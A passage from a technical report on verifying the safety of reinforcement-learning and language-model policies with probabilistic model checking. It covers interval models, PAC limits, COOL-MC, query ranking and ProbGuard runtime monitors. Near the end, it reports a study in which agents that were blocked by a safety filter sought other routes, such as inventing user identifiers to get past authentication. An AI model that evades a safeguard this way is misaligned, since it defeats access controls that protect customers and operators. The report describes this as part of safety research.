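A second tool, presented by Baier and colleagues in 2025, stores all probabilities as exact fractions. It also certifies that the model checker correctly identified the groups of states in which a run can stay forever. The certificate proves that a group is connected by giving each state's distance to and from one chosen state. On about 88% of 167 standard models, certifying the groups added less than 25% to the running time. On some models with more than 15 million states or very many groups, it nearly doubled the time or failed to finish within ten minutes. Certifying complete multi-objective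 queries at most doubled the time in many cases, though a few took much longer.

For pruning, certificates that bound the value of every state are more useful than those that bound only the initial value. Baier and colleagues describe work by Chatterjee, Quatmann and others that provides such certificates for expected rewards and for the probability of reaching a state. The checker for these certificates comes with a formal proof of correctness.

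### Probabilities known only within a range

A certificate proves a statement about the model, so it cannot detect whether the robot's real risk differs from the 0.1 in the file. An interval MDP allows for such errors by giving each transition probability a range. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within these ranges and add up to 1 for each action.

When transition probabilities are given as ranges, a solver can do a robust calculation, which assumes the probabilities that are worst for the policy, or a cooperative one, which assumes the best. In each round of value iteration, the robust calculation assigns as much probability as the ranges allow to the next states with the lowest values.

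Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each side of the die in the Orchard game with the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The highest winning probability was 0.6314 with a fair die, 0.4315 in the robust calculation and 0.7961 in the cooperative one. They note that shifting the die's probabilities by 1/36 affects the result much more than the players' strategy does.

When a single probability is uncertain, a designer can leave it as a parameter. If the lane's risk is p and b = 1, the short route's gap is 10 − 11(1 − p) = 11p − 1, so the routes tie at p = 1/11. Such formulas become unmanageable in larger models. Volk and colleagues report that the formula for the winning probability is already very large in the small Orchard game with 90 states. Storm can divide the parameter range into regions where a property holds and regions where it fails, without computing the formula.

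### A risk of one in a million

Probability ranges help only if they allow for every transition that can actually happen. Suppose a parked robot always stays where it is in the model, but the real robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the closed zone at each step. The model gives a violation probability of 0 for parking forever, even though a violation is certain eventually. At one step per second, a violation becomes more likely than not after about eight days.

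In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call an objective robust if a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is also nearly optimal in reality. Discounted reward is robust in this sense, but safety over an unlimited time is not. In their example, adapted from Littman and colleagues, an agent can stay safe forever by repeating one of two actions. If changing the probabilities by δ gives that action a small risk of failure, repeating it is certain to fail eventually, and the safest policy takes the other action at once. That policy is certain to fail in the original model. This happens for every δ above 0.

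The same effect limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee about safety. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, with high probability, the algorithm fails to output a near-optimal policy at most N times, where N depends only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy and confidence. Efficient algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for safety.

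A robot that must choose between two parking bays, one level and one slightly sloped, illustrates the proof. In the sloped bay, the robot rolls into the closed zone with probability δ at each step.

1. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most N bad outputs. Look at its first 2N + 1 steps.
2. Choose δ so small that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot does not roll during these steps, whichever bay has the slope.
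3. Without a roll, the algorithm's observations are the same in both cases, so it has no way to tell which bay is level.
4. No policy is nearly optimal in both cases. One that almost always stays in the first bay is almost certain to fail if that bay has the slope, and leaving it is almost certain to fail if the other one does.
5. To keep its promise, the algorithm would have to choose the first bay most of the time when that one is level and the second bay most of the time when the other is. With the same observations it cannot do both.

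Safe learning is still possible in some cases. Alur and colleagues point to algorithms with PAC guarantees that assume we know either a lower limit on the positive probabilities or which transitions are possible. They also cite a result by Yang, Littman and Carbin that a PAC algorithm exists for a temporal-logic requirement exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run meets it. "No violation in the first 10,000 steps" is such a requirement. If the model omits a risk of at most one in a million per step, the violation probability over those 10,000 steps is at most 0.01 higher than calculated.

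A designer who wants a verdict that covers unlimited time should therefore put more effort into finding missing transitions than into refining the probabilities. If the pruned model has no path into the zone, changing its positive probabilities cannot create one, though it can change which actions the pruning should have kept.

### The optimum moves with the model

If the lane's risk changes, so does V* or the set of policies that reach it. With b = 1, the results are:

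| Risk of the lane | Reward of the short route | V* | p_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 10.12 | 10.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.09 | 10.01 | 10.01 | 0.09 |
| 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 10 | 10 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 9.68 | 10 | 0 |

When the lane's risk is low enough, the robot starts to use it, which makes the optimal policy less safe. A designer who cautiously rounds the risk up from 0.09 to 0.1 will therefore get a pass when the check should fail. If the risk lies between 0.08 and 0.12, p_max is highest at 1/11 (about 0.091), so testing only the two endpoints would understate it.

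To distinguish a risk of 0.1 from one of 1/11 with 95% confidence, the designer would also need about 4,200 trial trips through the lane, and around 420 of them would enter the closed zone.

A standard robust query finds the policy with the best guaranteed reward for risks from 0.08 to 0.12. The short route guarantees only 9.68, so this policy takes the long route and never breaks the invariant. But a reward-maximising learner adapts to the risk it meets, and if that risk is 0.08, it takes the short route, which can break the invariant.

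A robust check therefore has to specify which model determines the optimal policies and which determines their violations. If the robot learns and works in the same environment, both steps must use the same model, and the designer wants the highest p_max over all plausible models, which is 1/11 for the range above. If the robot learns in a simulator with risk 0.08 and then drives where the risk is 0.12, its policy is optimal for a risk of 0.08 but breaks the invariant with the probability computed at 0.12.

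Two ordinary interval calculations and one more query give a cautious answer for both situations:

1. Compute a robust value for every state. In every plausible model, V is at least this high.
2. Compute a cooperative value for every action, the most it can earn in any plausible model. Delete the action if this is below the robust value of its state.
3. Find the highest violation probability over the remaining actions and all plausible probabilities.

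The second step keeps any action that is optimal in some plausible model, because the action's value in that model is at least the state's robust value and at most the action's own cooperative value. With b = 1, the short route's cooperative value is 10.12, more than the depot's robust value of 10, so the route stays and the bound on the probability of a violation is 0.12. This bound is exact for the robot from the simulator and too high for one that learns in the place where it works. With b = 0.5, the short route's value is at most 0.92 × 10.5 = 9.66, so the program deletes it and the machine passes for the whole range. The result bounds the probability of a violation directly, unlike the loss limits of Song and Marrero.

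The product MDP also assumes that the policy knows the exact state, but an agent may not be able to observe it. Volk and colleagues changed the Orchard game so that someone secretly removes fruit before the game starts. A player who could see the trees would win with probability 0.6657, while one who knows only which kinds of fruit are left can reach 0.6599. The second version took considerably longer to solve, and no algorithm can solve such problems in general. If a robot has poor sensors, its highest achievable reward may be below V*, and the check may then examine policies that the robot cannot follow.

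### How large a product is feasible?

An ordinary computer can usually handle products with millions of states. The 2025 tests by Baier and colleagues ran on a laptop processor with 32 gigabytes of memory and included models with more than 15 million states. For ten million states with three transitions each, the probabilities and next states alone take up about half a gigabyte. But an environment with a million states, a reward machine that counts to 200 and a two-state monitor can produce 400 million product states, which would need about 19 gigabytes for the same data.

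Storm can store a model with repeated patterns more compactly as a decision diagram, a graph that represents each pattern only once. In the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, the Orchard game's 22,469 states fit into a diagram with 88 nodes, and its 44,954 transitions fit into one with 946. A random map with few repeated patterns would probably benefit much less.

A rule about the past can also need a large monitor. Baier and colleagues tested a property that depends on what happened k steps before an event. For k = 12, a deterministic automaton had 4,098 states, while an unambiguous automaton, which can have several possible next states but at most one accepting run for each input, had 14. Using the unambiguous automaton reduced the product with their Markov chain from 7,555 to 1,384 states. Their method applies only to Markov chains, so it could help test one fixed policy but not all optimal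 policies at once.

Bisimulation minimisation merges states that have the same labels and rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. It reduced the Orchard game by 95%, to roughly 1,100 states. Most of this reduction probably comes from the symmetry between the four fruits, which can be permuted in 24 ways.

For a safety check, the program may merge two states only if they also agree on the monitor's label. Otherwise, it could merge a state in which the invariant still holds with one in which it is already broken. If the invariant concerned only the cherries, cherries and apples would no longer be interchangeable, and the program could merge fewer states.

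## Does a verdict about optimal policies hold for a trained agent?

A verdict about optimal policies does not automatically hold for a trained agent. The check examines policies that come from solving the model, but a trained agent follows whatever policy its learning algorithm had reached when training stopped. Suppose the parcel robot tries each route five times and from then on always takes the one with the higher average reward. The long route earns 10 every time. With b = 1, the short route averages 11 if all five trips succeed, and at most 8.8 if any of them enters the zone. All five succeed with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so 59% of robots trained this way settle on the short route, although the machine passes the check. With b = 2, the averages are 12 and at most 9.6, so again 59% take the short route and 41% take the long one, although this machine fails the check.

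With 1,000 tries per route, the robots' behaviour matches the verdicts more closely. About 16% still take the short route with b = 1, and nearly all take it with b = 2. Real learning algorithms are less crude, but a neural network can still choose badly in rare states when it generalises from common ones.

### Evidence that a trained policy is near-optimal

The bounds for ε-optimal policies can be applied to a trained agent only if its expected return can be shown to be within ε of optimal. Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, but the proofs typically assume that the algorithm stores a separate value for every state-action pair and visits each pair infinitely often. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained for a finite time.

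The designer could instead measure the agent's average reward. With b = 1, a loss of at most 0.01 guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.01. A single trip can earn anything from 0 to 11, so establishing such a small loss with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million test trips using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. Bounds that account for how little the rewards vary require fewer trips, but still thousands. Counting violations takes far fewer. If 299 test trips pass without a violation, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.01.

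In a finite model, the designer can also compute the trained policy's expected reward exactly and subtract it from V*. But this requires the Markov chain that the policy induces, and the designer can compute the violation probability directly from the same chain. ε-optimality is therefore unnecessary for checking a single finished policy, but it is useful before training, when there is no policy to examine.

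### Checking the policy itself

To check a trained policy, a program starts in the initial product state and asks the policy what it would do there. It adds the next states that can follow, asks again in each of them, and stops when no new states appear. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a | s, u), the chain moves from product state x = (s, u, q) to y with probability

P(x, y) = Σ π(a | s, u) · P×(x, a, y),

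where the sum runs over all actions a. In the Python style used for the product, this is

```
def chain(x):
    s, u, q = x
    return [(w * p, y) for a, w in policy(s, u)
                       for p, y in delta(x, a)]
```

If the same next state appears more than once in the list, its total probability is the sum of the listed probabilities. The policy receives s and u but not the monitor's state q. The model checker then computes the probability of reaching "broken". If the parcel robot has learned to take the short route with probability 0.02, that probability is 0.002, regardless of the bonus.

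COOL-MC is a tool that does this for environments written in PRISM's language, with Storm as the model checker. It only calls the policy and never looks inside it, so the network can have any number of layers and neurons. Its original version treated a randomised policy as if it always took its likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with positive probability instead, as in the formula above. They compared the two methods on agents trained for three simple games:

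| Game and property | States, likeliest action only | Result | Time | States, actual policy | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 123 | 0.7 | 2.5 s | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 0 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1 | 1,313 s |

In Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the older method reports that the agent never collides, although a collision is certain. The query has no time limit, so even a small chance of a wrong move, repeated often enough, presumably makes a collision certain. With a risk of 0.002 per trip, the parcel robot would have a 0.86 probability of entering the zone at least once in 1,000 trips. The check must therefore use the policy as it will run. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action,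 the older method is the right one.

When a network chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Unless the real robot does the same, the verdict is about a different policy from the one the robot follows.

Building the chain took almost all of the time in these experiments. The method requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. It could also handle an agent with finite memory if the designer added that memory to the state, but this would make the chain larger.

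### Asking only where the answer matters

Many decisions have no effect on safety, so the program may not need to query them. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) compute an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for every state. These are the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe over all policies that agree with the decisions queried so far, so the true probability always lies between them. A state's importance is the most that the choice of action there can change the optimistic estimate. The program queries the policy in the most important states, deletes the actions the policy did not choose, and recomputes both estimates.

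The parcel robot has a choice only in the depot, where its two estimates start at 1 and 0.9. The depot's importance is 0.1. One query makes the two estimates equal.

Their first experiment used a grid with 196 states in which slippery tiles surround a pool of lava. For one trained agent, 33 queries were enough to classify every state. The agent was certain to avoid the lava from 145 states but not from the other 51. When queries were chosen at random, getting the same result required querying almost every state. A second agent was certain to avoid the lava from every state where that was possible. The first agent had always started training from the same place and the second from random places, but both had trained on the same reward, so checking the reward alone could not have distinguished them.

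On a drone model with 25,517 states, the method took about 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 without it. The drone's controllers had been designed to be safe, and they were required to avoid collisions and stay within bounds with probability 0.95. At the two highest levels of wind noise, the method still found 15 and 775 states in which the controller missed this requirement but a better controller would have met it.

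For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but removed the guarantee, because an untested state in a group that passes may be unsafe. The method also works only for deterministic policies.

The pessimistic estimate holds for every policy that makes the same choices in the queried states. If training continues, the designer can repeat just those queries, and the guarantee still holds if the answers are unchanged.

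### Language models that choose the actions

A language model can also serve as a policy if a program describes the current state in words and turns the reply into an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) added support for such policies to COOL-MC in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. The model receives a new prompt in each state, and its reply doesn't depend on earlier states. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, making the policy deterministic.

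They tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In Frozen Lake, the slippery grid with holes, four of them fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell, but it never reached the goal either, because its chain had only four states and the goal is six moves from the start. In a taxi task, three of the five were certain to run out of fuel. These results are weak evidence about today's models, which are far stronger.

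The time each reply takes matters more here than the chain's size. One model that reasons before it answers needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, and it exceeded the five-hour limit on a simple stock market. The verdict covers the combination of language model, prompt, seed and the program that reads the replies, and a differently worded prompt may produce a different policy. If the deployed model samples its replies at random, the check needs the probability of each action, which the software that ran the models did not provide.

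A year later, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, took a different approach with two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The language model reads the PRISM code and the requirement, then writes all the weights of a small neural network, without any training or reward. If necessary, it corrects the weights after seeing a list of optimal actions, and again after seeing Storm's result. The network is the policy, so querying it is fast and its answers don't vary.

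Gross ran this three times with each model on Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network that the program accepted reached the highest possible probability of success. Getting an accepted network often took several attempts. Across all the experiments, 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong shape, mostly because a weight matrix had a few rows too many or too few.

The taxi task shows that equally good policies can differ in safety. All six networks written for it were certain to complete two jobs. Gross then checked them against a fuel reserve that the language models had not been told about. Until both jobs are done, the taxi must have at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carries a passenger. Four networks were certain to keep the reserve and two were certain to break it. If the reward is 1 for completing both jobs, all six policies are optimal, with p_min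 = 0 and p_max = 1. A check on all optimal policies would therefore fail this reward, although four of the six networks are safe.

Gross also ran the procedure six times with the reserve as part of the requirement. In five runs, the first network was already certain to meet the requirement. In the sixth, the first network was certain to fail, but after corrections based on the list of optimal actions, it was certain to meet the requirement too.

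In one of the other five runs, the same kind of correction raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but made the network certain to violate the requirement. One round of feedback from Storm fixed this. Conversely, two networks for the original taxi task chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and were still certain to complete both jobs, because they never reached the states where their mistakes mattered. The share of optimal actions is therefore poor evidence that a policy is near-optimal, since one bad action in a state the agent must pass through can make the whole task fail.

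A verdict also may not hold for what the agent does after the point where the model ends. When Gross checked the six taxi networks on a third job, four completed it with certainty and two never did. The two-job model ends after the second job, so it contained no state in which this fault could appear.

The largest model had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Some of the environments are well known, so the language models may have seen similar policies in training. The experiments show that a language model can write a good controller for a small task with a complete formal description. They don't test what a language model learns when it is trained with a reward machine.

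### When there is no model to start from

All of these methods need an MDP of the environment. When none is available, a program can estimate a Markov chain from the agent's observed behavior. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this for household agents driven by a language model and for self-driving cars.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state of the chain. The program then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. If it has left state i a total of nᵢ times, nᵢⱼ of them for state j, and the expert considers kᵢ next states possible, the estimated probability is

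(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Adding one to each transition count prevents the program from treating a transition as impossible just because it has not happened yet. For example, if there are three possible next states and one of them never occurred in 184 observations, its estimated probability is 1/187, or about 0.5%.

While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor warns the agent or stops it. Without the monitor, the household agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks. With warnings at a threshold of 0.9, it behaved unsafely in 14% of runs and completed 48% of its tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10% of its tasks. In the driving tests, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds in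 advance at a threshold that raised no false alarms. A stricter threshold extended this to 38.7 seconds but raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

If the program has observed enough runs, the chain's violation probability is statistically guaranteed to be within a chosen distance of the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving tasks need between 185 and 1,016, but only if the program leaves out the added ones and so treats unseen transitions as impossible. The experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee does not cover any of these chains, as Wang and Wei acknowledge. The monitor's measured results don't depend on the guarantee.

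Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is too large for many safety checks. A check with that error could not distinguish the parcel robot's short route, which has a risk of 0.1, from the long one. The added ones also keep the program from reporting a violation probability of exactly 0 wherever the expert considers a path to a violation possible. Without them, it can report 0 for a violation that is rare but possible.

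The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose an agent turns left at the first crossroads half the time, and enters the closed zone at the second if and only if it turned left at the first. A chain that records only which crossroads the agent has reached gives a risk of 0.5 at the second in every run, even with more data, while the true risk is either 0 or 1, depending on the first turn.

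A Markov chain's main limitation for checking a reward machine is that it has no actions. It describes what one agent has done, so it can't show which other behaviour would earn more reward. A program can't compute V*, action gaps or p_max from it, and further training can make it out of date.

### What this means for general agents

Very little work of this kind exists for agents built on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents, based on a systematic search in May 2026. It identifies only one of them, ProbGuard, as using probabilistic model checking on agents' plans. It also mentions one system outside its selection, AgentGuard, which learns an MDP from an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. The review does not list the framework of Gross and colleagues,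 and a later repeat of its search turned up ten relevant studies that the first had missed, so its count is too low, though probably not by much.

The method in this report can't currently certify a general agent that writes software or browses the web. Such an agent has no finite model with known probabilities, and its next action can depend on everything it has read so far. V* is also unknown, so we can't tell how far the agent is from optimal. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can take hundreds.

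Language models cannot yet reliably write the missing model. On one benchmark cited in the survey, GPT-4o, an older model, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were valid in form 96% of the time but had the right meaning only 25% of the time, compared with 34% for the best specially trained model. Newer language models may well do better, but a check can still return a convincing pass if the model it uses is wrong.

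The agent may also take actions that no designer thought to include in the task model. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on customer service tasks in which a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, the agents often looked for another, for instance by inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication step. A hand-written model of the task would probably not have included such an action.

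The method is more realistic for a narrow part of an agent's work. A refund, for example, may pass through a few fixed stages: identity confirmed, refund approved, money sent. If the surrounding software allows no other way to send money, a designer can model these stages, check a reward machine written for them, and later query the trained agent in each one. The agent would have to receive only the current stage and the modeled facts, because a customer's message in its prompt could change its decision in ways the check did not cover.
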